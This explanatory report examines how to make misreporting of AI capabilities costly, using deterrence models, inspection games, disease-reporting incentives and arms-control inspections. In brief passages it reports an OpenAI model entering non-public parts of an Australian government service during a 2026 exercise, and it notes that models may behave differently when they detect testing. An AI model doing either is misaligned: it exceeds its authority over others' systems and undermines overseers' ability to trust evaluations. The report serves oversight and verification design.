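# Making misreporting of AI capabilities costly for states and developers

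## What do developers and states report about AI, and how can a report be false?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems regularly make statements of fact about them, such as how much computing went into a model, how it performed on a test of dangerous skills, who may use it, and what has gone wrong. Governments have started to make such statements too, or at least to discuss making them. Any statement of this kind to a regulator, another state, investors or the public is a *report*, and a report that a law or an agreement requires is a *declaration*. *Misreporting* is making a report that one knows, or should know, is false or misleading. It includes leaving out important information.

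Outsiders depend on these reports because they can see little for themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is a brief on how one party could check another's statements about the most capable models. In it, independent scientists concluded that current techniques for studying a model's inner workings cannot reliably prove anything about those workings to someone else. Even developers find many properties of their own models hard to establish. The Board also judged that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight, but this does not settle what a developer or state would lose by reporting falsely.

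### Training runs, evaluation results and deployment claims

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its weights. A *training run* is the computation that works out those numbers from data. Engineers measure its size in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, they commonly estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Meta reported in 2024 that the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10¹¹ times 1.56 × 10¹³ is roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta gave.

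Lawmakers use such figures to decide which developers must report to them. A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a training run or accept limits on it. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ and California at 10²⁶, so a run the size of Meta's exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's. FLOP are a crude proxy for danger, but they are a practical basis for regulation. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board explains, the most capable models need enormous computing resources (the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade), those resources sit in large data centres that are fairly easy to find, and only a few companies have them. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

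Developers also report what a model can do, based on *capability evaluations*, which often test whether it can do something dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it applied stricter safeguards as a result. Evaluation results depend on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into getting the model's best performance. They can give it better instructions, software tools, more attempts or extra training. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model, too little effort by the testers, or both, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which.

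*Deployment claims* concern how a model is used, including who has access, which safeguards are on, and what incidents occurred. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) includes an example. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. It also said it had no evidence that the model accessed records of individual patients. The Australian government may have logs that confirm or contradict the first claim, because the model entered its service. The second claim describes what OpenAI found, so it could be true even if OpenAI's search was shallow.

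### Who gains from which falsehood

A developer or state can make a report false by claiming less capability or activity than there is (*understatement*), claiming more (*overstatement*), or omitting something. Who will read the report mainly determines which of these a developer or state is tempted to do.

Developers are usually tempted to understate a model's size or danger to regulators, because a bigger or more dangerous model brings more duties. A developer whose training totals 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could appear to fall below California's threshold by counting only the main run and leaving out the additional training that followed. California's legislators anticipated this and included later fine-tuning in the count, but someone still has to add up the FLOP honestly. The same developer has reason to overstate its precautions, for example by saying a safeguard is active on every version of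 a product when it covers only some.

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their models' capabilities to the public. They want customers to believe that a model is both excellent and safe, and these claims can conflict, since a model that finds and repairs flaws in software can probably also find flaws to exploit. With investors, the incentive is almost always to overstate, in order to raise money. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases on the app, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

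These audiences can see what a developer tells the others. If a company tells investors that its model can do a research chemist's work and tells a regulator that the model knows no dangerous chemistry, each statement is evidence against the other. A developer that wants to overstate a model's capabilities to one audience and understate them to another has to keep each audience from seeing the other's report. This is harder for a listed company than for a private one, and harder still for a company that advertises.

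A state facing a rival will understate its AI capabilities if it wants to conceal a programme, or to break an agreement without provoking a response. If it feels weak, it may overstate them to make the rival hesitate.

Omission is the hardest case to judge, because every sentence in the report can be true. A developer might run five safety tests and publish only the three that went well, or report a reassuringly low score for a dangerous capability without mentioning how briefly testers tried to raise it. To call this misreporting, a reader needs a standard for what a complete report contains, which laws and agreements can supply. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an omission is deceptive, and hard to punish it as a lie.

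### The Soviet missile claims, 1957 to 1961

The best-known case of a state overstating its strength began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. In October the same type of rocket put the Sputnik satellite into orbit. The technical achievement was real, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then used it to suggest that the country had many such missiles. In November 1959 he told Soviet journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, and on another occasion he compared missile production to making sausages. In fact the Soviet Union had only a handful of launch pads from which an R-7 could reach the United States. When his son Sergei asked him about the sausage comparison, Sergei later recalled, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans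 believed his claims.

For some years many of them did. American spy planes had covered only part of Soviet territory, and their flights over it stopped in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down. A supposed "missile gap" became an issue in that year's presidential election. In August 1960 the American satellite programme Corona returned its first usable film from orbit, and over the following year analysts searched the photographs for launch sites and found very few. Information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer passing secrets to the West, also indicated that the Soviet force was small. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that force at 50 to 100 launchers. In September it cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made American superiority public in a speech that October.

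Khrushchev's bluff lasted about four years and was not obviously irrational. It won him considerable deference for rockets he did not have, especially while he was pressing the Western powers over Berlin. But his claims also helped persuade the United States to build missiles faster, which widened its real lead. Historians often list the exposed Soviet weakness among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

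The missile case applies only partly to AI. Early missile launch sites were large, fixed and visible from above, so counting them settled the question. A government that boasts of a data centre it has not built could be caught in a similar way, but photographs can't show whether a model has the extraordinary abilities a government claims for it. The parallel is closer in how rivals react, because a rival that believes an overstatement may well respond by racing.

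### Lies, mistakes and test behaviour

The American estimate of June 1961 was also badly wrong, but nobody had lied. Analysts had little evidence and feared the worst. AI developers also make honest errors. A company may test a model in good faith, report that it cannot carry out some attack, and learn months later that users have made it do so with a technique that did not exist when the company tested it.

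Now suppose the company knew of the technique and chose not to use it because it wanted a low score. That would be misreporting, even though the model and the published score would be the same in both cases. Only the company's test records, its internal messages or an employee's account could show the difference. The words "should know" in the definition cover a case in between, where a developer never looked because it preferred not to find out. A rule against only deliberate lies would reward developers for not looking, but punishing every error would give them a reason to test and publish less.

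Unlike a missile or a factory, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A developer can then report exactly what it saw and still mislead everyone, including itself, about what the model can do.

### Who must report what at the end of 2026

Some developers must now report on their models by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the 10²⁵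 FLOP threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The developer must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Both laws carry fines. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the US federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

There is much less reporting between states. No agreement requires any government to declare its own training runs or those of its companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one design that computer scientists are discussing. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the political questions.

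The existing politics are mostly between the United States and China. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry announced the session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), and CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* identified the leads as Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

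A summit in Washington followed within days. The US and Chinese governments agreed there on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a further AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On the same day, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

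Early in November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the United States and China were establishing the alert channel, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Sharing methods would be useful, but it falls well short of sharing results. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for that month's exchange and had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected to raise pre-release checks on advanced systems, but China's public summary did not list them.

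Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence as one area for cooperation, alongside farm goods and energy, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The account does not mention declaring training runs, sharing test results, or a November session of the dialogue. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

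The next day, Bessent described the one concrete result, an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. If either government later states that it is complying, it will be making a deployment claim about its own armed forces, whose internal workings the other government can barely see.

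Either government could send a false warning through the incident channel, but it is more likely to fail to report an incident at all. Without an agreed definition of an incident, neither could show that the other had broken a promise by staying silent. They also describe the subject differently, with the White House speaking of "super intelligence" incidents and Beijing calling the forum an AI dialogue. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

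## When does a false report stop paying?

A developer or government considering a false report can weigh what it would gain against what it would lose if caught. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published 1968) analysed lawbreaking in this way, from burglary to tax evasion. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people mainly in what they stand to gain and lose, and an authority can influence their behaviour by changing either.

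### Gain, penalty and the chance of discovery

The gain from a false report, G, is how much better off a state or developer is after an undetected false report than after an honest one. The penalty, F, is what it loses if the false report is detected, whether through fines, lost contracts or a rival state's retaliation. The probability of detection is p.

Suppose a developer hides a dangerous capability, releases its model six months early, and wins customers who stay even after the lie comes out. It keeps the gain, G, whatever happens, and pays a penalty, F, with probability p. On average the lie is worth G − pF, so it stops being profitable once pF is at least G.

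Now suppose that discovery also eliminates the gain, for example because a regulator has the model withdrawn before it earns anything. The liar gains G with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p, so lying gains (1 − p)G − pF on average. This falls to zero when p reaches G/(G + F).

For a lie worth $1 billion, the detection probability has to be at least:

| Penalty | If the liar keeps the gain | If discovery cancels the gain |
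|---|---|---|
| $1 million | no probability is enough | 99.9% |
| $1.8 billion | 56% | 36% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 9% |

California's law allows a fine of at most $1 million for one violation. A developer certain of paying it would still keep 99.9% of its $1 billion gain. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.8 billion for a company with turnover of $60 billion. Taking away the gain makes a big difference when the fine is small, but hardly any when the fine is very large.

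Large fines can reduce the need for expensive detection, but only up to what a company owns. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch almost none of them and fine those few enormously. But if a developer is worth $5 billion and would keep its $1 billion gain from misreporting even if caught, no fine can bring the detection probability needed to deter it below 20%.

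Some evidence also suggests that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker cites a common view among judges to that effect, and studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. In his model, this means the offenders liked risk. But burglars and robbers are a poor guide to how companies with legal departments behave, and a cautious company might respond more to the size of the fine.

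The relevant p is the probability of detecting the lie that the developer or state would actually choose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes this point about treaties. If inspectors would catch 95% of false statements about known data centres but only 20% of secret data centres, a government that wants to cheat will build a secret one, so p for the whole arrangement is roughly 20%. This may be too pessimistic where the secret route is much more expensive, since the extra expense reduces G.

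### Why inspectors check at random

So far p has been fixed, but an inspector chooses how often to check, and that choice depends on how much lying the inspector expects. Game theorists call this an inspection game and began studying it in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental control.

A small example shows how it works. A regulator receives a report and can check it for $10 million. A check always exposes a lie before it does any harm, while a lie that goes unchecked does $500 million of harm to the public. The developer gains $1 billion from a successful lie and loses $1.8 billion from a failed one. In millions of dollars, with the regulator's result first and the developer's second, the possible outcomes are:

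| | Developer is honest | Developer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator checks | −10, 0 | −10, −1,800 |
| Regulator does not check | 0, 0 | −500, +1,000 |

No fixed pair of choices by the regulator and the developer is stable. If the regulator always checks, the developer will be honest, and the checks will waste money. If the regulator then stops checking, the developer will lie, which makes checking worthwhile again.

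In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides act at random. The regulator must check just often enough that the developer gains nothing on average by lying. If the regulator checks with probability c, then 1,000(1 − c) − 1,800c = 0, so c is about 0.36, which is G/(G + F) again. The developer must lie just often enough that the regulator does equally well whether or not it checks. If the developer lies with probability r, then 10 = 500r, so r is 0.02. In general, r is the cost of a check divided by the harm from an undiscovered lie.

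Out of 100 such reports, two would be false. The regulator would check about 36 of the 100 and would probably miss one of the false ones. Some lying remains because checks stop being worth their cost once fewer than 2% of reports are false.

Random checks matter because a liar can work around a pattern. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculated how often they should have checked. Passengers gain nothing by dodging the fare when the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. Munich's figures were close to that, and in theory the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that they fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. An AI regulator that checked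 only the largest developer, or only in January, would have the same problem.

In equilibrium, if the legislature raises the developer's penalty from $1.8 billion to $9 billion, the regulator needs to check only 10% of reports, but 2% of all reports are still false. This is because the developer's rate of lying depends on the regulator's costs, which the higher penalty does not change. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. According to the review of earlier work in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), inspectors in laboratory experiments do check less when punishments rise, but offenders respond to punishment more than the theory predicts. The paradox also depends on who keeps the fine. Munich's transport company kept it, so a higher fine would have made checking more profitable and, in Avenhaus's model, reduced fare dodging.

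A regulator can do better by publicly binding itself to check 36% of reports, which leaves the developer with no reason to lie. It then spends an average of $3.6 million per report on checks. Without that commitment, it loses an average of $10 million per report in equilibrium, either on a check or through undiscovered lies.

The promised rate of checks is hard to maintain. Once developers stop lying, the checks find nothing, and finance officials will want to cut them. Writing the rate into a law or treaty would help. The inspector also must not run out of checks. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel models an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other side can count. If the inspector can commit to the right random strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain, but nothing deters it from breaking them after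 the last one.

### Late discovery and empty threats

These calculations assume that a check works immediately and that a penalty always follows, but neither assumption is safe for AI. A training run may take only a few months, and afterwards its owner can copy the weights. If a regulator discovers the lie a year later, it can still impose a fine, but the developer has probably kept much of the gain. With the $1.8 billion penalty, this raises the necessary detection probability from 36% towards 56%.

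*Timely inspection and deterrence* defines "critical time" as the longest period within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. How much timeliness matters depends on the penalty. Avenhaus considers a facility where a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to detect any violation, and where the violator's gain grows steadily until then. If the penalty is larger than a full year's gain, the annual inspection is enough, and extra visits only add costs and false alarms. If the penalty is smaller, inspectors may have to come earlier.

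*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that have agreed to restrain their AI development. In one example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if it cooperates and 1.0 if the other country catches it advancing in secret. The paper's figures imply a payoff of about 3.2 if the secret advance succeeds. Compared with cooperating, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a chance of timely detection of about 32% is enough to remove the incentive to cheat (0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 0.32). This holds even though the monitoring would take about 31 months on average to detect cheating and the window for catching it is only about 12 months.

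That is encouraging if both governments calculate as the model assumes. But a government that cheated anyway, because it overrated its own secrecy or badly wanted to win, would succeed about 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% with the same window would require reducing the average time to a finding from 31 months to about five. Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will join voluntarily if monitoring costs it more than cooperation is worth. So monitoring that would deter a calculating government may give its rival very little protection if that government is reckless.

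A penalty deters a liar only if the liar expects someone to impose it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a state deciding whether to attack a coalition that may or may not respond. The state attacks if the chance of a response is below B/(B + C), where B is its benefit from attacking and C is the harm it would suffer from the coalition's response. This is the same formula as before, with the coalition's resolve in place of the inspector's skill.

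Deterring false AI reports requires both detection and punishment. Suppose an inspector has a 60% chance of exposing a lie, but the government has only a 50% chance of then withdrawing the model and collecting the fine. The liar faces a 30% chance of punishment, which is below the 36% needed to deter lying when the penalty is $1.8 billion. Very large penalties may be especially hard to believe in. A government will hesitate to bankrupt a company over a false report if it regards the company as vital to its economy or army, and other states will hesitate to break off trade with a major power.

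### When most of the accused are honest

Inspectors also accuse honest people. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 are false, and its test flags 90% of the false reports and 5% of the honest ones. It will catch nine of the 10 liars, but it will also accuse about 50 of the 990 honest reporters. Only nine of the roughly 59 accused, or about 15%, are guilty.

Most of the alarms are false because nearly all the reports are true, not because the test is especially bad. The share of alarms that are false rises as deterrence improves. If only one report in 1,000 were false, fewer than 2% of those accused would be guilty. A regulator that fined everyone its test flagged would mostly be fining honest developers.

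Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence, because honest developers can no longer be sure of avoiding punishment. If an honest developer has a probability *a* of being penalized by mistake, and discovery cancels a liar's gain, the probability of detecting a lie must be at least (G + *a*F)/(G + F) to deter lying. With a gain (G) of $1 billion and a penalty (F) of $1.8 billion, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required detection probability from 36% to 39%, and a rate of 30% raises it to 55%.

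A second test makes accusations much more reliable. If the regulator applies another test with the same error rates to the 59 accused, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about eight liars and two or three honest reporters will fail both. More than three-quarters of those who fail twice are then liars. However, the chance of catching any one liar falls from 90% to 81%, and the second test takes time. It therefore makes sense to investigate further after a first alarm, and to impose penalties only if the investigation supports the accusation.

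Insisting on no false alarms would be a mistake, because in Avenhaus's model an inspector who never wrongly accuses anyone also never detects anything. The only way to rule out false accusations is to ignore all the evidence. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector announce a tolerable rate of false alarms and keep to it, choosing the lowest rate at which lying no longer benefits the inspected party.

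AI evaluations are likely to produce many honest discrepancies. An outside tester who gets a higher score than the developer reported may have uncovered a lie, or may have used better elicitation. Two testers who use the same flawed method will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement proves less than the calculation above suggests.

### What honesty costs

G is how much better off the reporter is after lying successfully than after telling the truth, so it includes avoiding any bad consequences of telling the truth. A developer that hides a dangerous capability avoids delays, extra safeguards and bad publicity. Avoiding these may well matter more to the developer than anything it gains directly from the lie.

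Public health offers a clear example of a truthful report that hurt the country making it. On 24 November 2021, South African scientists identified a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days many countries had banned travel from South Africa and its neighbours. On 27 November, the foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill in detecting variants (DIRCO, *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries*, 2021). Two tourism associations surveyed their members, and 390 businesses reported losing a total of 940 million rand, nearly $60 million at the time.

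The bans achieved little. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* traced infections among people who had attended and concluded that Omicron had reached Europe by 14 November. In January 2022 the emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries to lift or ease such bans (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *IHR Emergency Committee*, 2022). It also warned that the bans might "discourage transparent and rapid reporting" of new variants (UNWTO, *Blanket Travel Restrictions Don’t Work*).

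South Africa reported Omicron even though Britain had banned its flights a year earlier, after South African scientists reported another variant. The Omicron case therefore shows how much a country can lose by reporting honestly, but it can't show that such losses make governments lie.

Meningitis reporting provides better evidence of that. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined what 54 African countries reported to the WHO. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj pilgrimage, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and governments may have feared that if they reported cases, their citizens would face closer scrutiny at the border. Compared with the earlier trend, about 5% of the countries stopped reporting meningitis each year. From 1996 an international group supplied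 subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic. The trend then reversed, and about 6% more countries reported each year.

Reporting of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no such swings. The fall in meningitis reports was also steepest in countries with little history of the disease, where a claim of no cases was easiest to believe. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that their data cannot prove cause and effect, and the decline looks less certain when they use measles as a comparison. The WHO also standardised its reporting methods in the 1990s, which probably explains part of the recovery. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if governments hide outbreaks when reporting them would hurt the country and lies are hard to detect. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, likewise found that reporting delays came from unwillingness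 to report as well as from poor surveillance.

Reducing the cost of honesty deters lying just as raising the penalty does. Suppose that $700 million of the developer's $1 billion gain from lying comes from avoiding the costs of telling the truth. If the regulator removes $500 million of those costs, the gain, G, falls to $500 million. With a penalty, F, of $1.8 billion, the necessary detection probability drops from 36% to 22%. Doubling the penalty to $3.6 billion would have the same effect, because the necessary probability depends only on the ratio of G to F.

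An honest report of a dangerous capability must still lead to precautions, even if they burden the developer, because that is the purpose of reporting. But a regulator could promise not to use a promptly filed incident report as grounds for a fine, keep trade secrets confidential, or help pay for safeguards, much as the vaccine programme rewarded countries for reporting. These measures would cost far less than the travel bans did and leave the necessary precautions in place.

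In *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), Malani and Laxminarayan model a government that has private but uncertain evidence of an outbreak. They find that better tests may fail to encourage disclosure, because a country loses more trade when its report is based on a reliable test. Sanctions on countries suspected of hiding an outbreak do encourage disclosure, because staying silent then also carries a penalty. A government that admits to having a dangerous AI system could face the same problem, with rivals reacting more strongly the more they trust its tests. It would have less to lose by disclosing if those rivals also responded to suspicious silence.

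## Have challenge inspections exposed or deterred states that lied?

Several arms treaties let a government that distrusts another member's report, or its silence, request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules. Members declare their stockpiles and certain factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors routinely check those declarations. Challenge inspections cover whatever a member may have left out. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called them the most significant part of the convention, but no member is known to have requested one in almost 30 years.

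### From the request to the report

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control. It sends the request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council. The request must identify the site, say which rule the other state may be breaking, and include the information behind the suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of the Council's members (31 of 41) vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

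The deadlines are in an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. For a site that the state never declared, the slowest timetable the rules allow is:

| Hours after the inspectors land | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The director-general tells the accused state which site they will visit |
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
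| 24 | It accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or proposes a wider one |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the boundary and start watching the exits |
| 108 | The state lets them in |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The accused state can therefore have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and opening it. The state has less time to open declared sites. The shortest limit for access is 27 hours after inspectors land, according to a timetable for American companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006).

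Five days may be too short to dismantle a chemical plant and remove every trace of what it made, but it would be ample time to remove an AI model. Inspectors at the boundary are allowed to check departing lorries, but not people or their private cars. The weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket.

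Once inspectors are inside, the host can use *managed access* to shield secrets, as long as it still helps to answer their question. It may cover equipment, log off computers, clear papers from offices, or limit chemical tests to checking for banned or controlled substances. It may also let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is irrelevant, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

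The final report, due within 30 days of the inspection, sets out the facts and assesses how far the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

### Why nobody has requested one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* confirmed in July 2025 that no state had requested a challenge inspection since 1997, and no request has become public since that update. The threat of inspection may have deterred all cheating, or members may find the procedure so unattractive that cheats have little to fear from it.

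Syria is strong evidence against the first explanation. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared its stockpile. By October 2024 it had amended that declaration 20 times and OPCW staff still had 26 unresolved issues with it, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December. In May 2026, with the new government's support, an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

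So Assad's government hid weapons for 11 years while any other member could have demanded an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discussed that option after a 2018 attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, but no government requested one. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after investigators found that its forces had used chemical weapons, and restored them after Assad's fall (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Losing a vote matters little to a government fighting for survival. The threat of inspection may still have deterred governments with more to lose, since states that obey the rules out of fear leave no record of it.

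Members do suspect each other of violations. The United States has publicly accused both Russia and Iran of breaking the convention. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches since 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, and has asked the OPCW to help identify those responsible. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* raised reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan and called on Sudan's government to publish the findings of its own investigation.

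One likely reason for this restraint is that a failed accusation would hurt the accuser. The accuser has to hand over information that may expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. The accused then has days to remove any evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, their report helps a state that may be guilty, and the Council may scrutinize the accuser.

The accused state could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own military laboratories or chemical companies. This threat probably matters most between major powers, and it does not explain why nobody challenged Syria, which had little to retaliate with.

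Syria had a powerful ally in Russia. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) concludes that states do not use challenge inspections against violators with a great-power patron, although it gives no figures for this. Russia would have needed 30 other votes on the Council to block an inspection of Syria, but it could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council. A government that expects no punishment to follow has less reason to accept the consequences of making an accusation. Any benefit from exposing a cheat would also go to all 193 members, while the accuser would face most of the harm.

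Members have also used less confrontational alternatives to challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. Some of these hosts were victims and wanted the inspectors to come, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. A state with something to hide is less likely to invite inspectors, and the OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as the OPCW (2025) reminded members that October.

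Disuse has also left many members not fully prepared for a challenge inspection. By May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. These gaps could easily delay an inspection that has to start within hours.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

Nuclear inspections have come closer to testing whether challenge inspections work against states that lie. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In 1992 it let in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members' nuclear material stays in peaceful use. That May it declared that it had extracted plutonium from damaged reactor fuel only once, in 1990. It put the amount at about 90 grams, well below the several kilograms a bomb requires.

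The inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory at Yongbyon where the work had taken place and sampled its waste. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate. Extraction removes the existing americium, so the amount present later shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples pointed to several extractions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said came from producing it, which suggested that there was more plutonium and more waste somewhere else.

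American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites in North Korea that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and the country appeared to have disguised them. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection, which the agency can seek when routine visits and a state's explanations are not enough. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. After viewing the photographs, the agency's governing board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the case as a precedent for inspectors acting on intelligence from member states.

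On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which required three months' notice. On 1 April the board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect.

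The inspectors never got into the two sites. In 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made. That October it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors, and the United States agreed to delay the disputed inspection until the new reactors were well under way. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

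The inspectors exposed North Korea's lie within months, but the country faced no serious penalty and gained a valuable agreement. Exposing the lie still did some good, because it led to an eight-year freeze on plutonium production. North Korea probably also didn't realise how much the agency could learn from a few wipes, and a detection method can't deter a state that doesn't know about it.

### Inspections that accuse nobody

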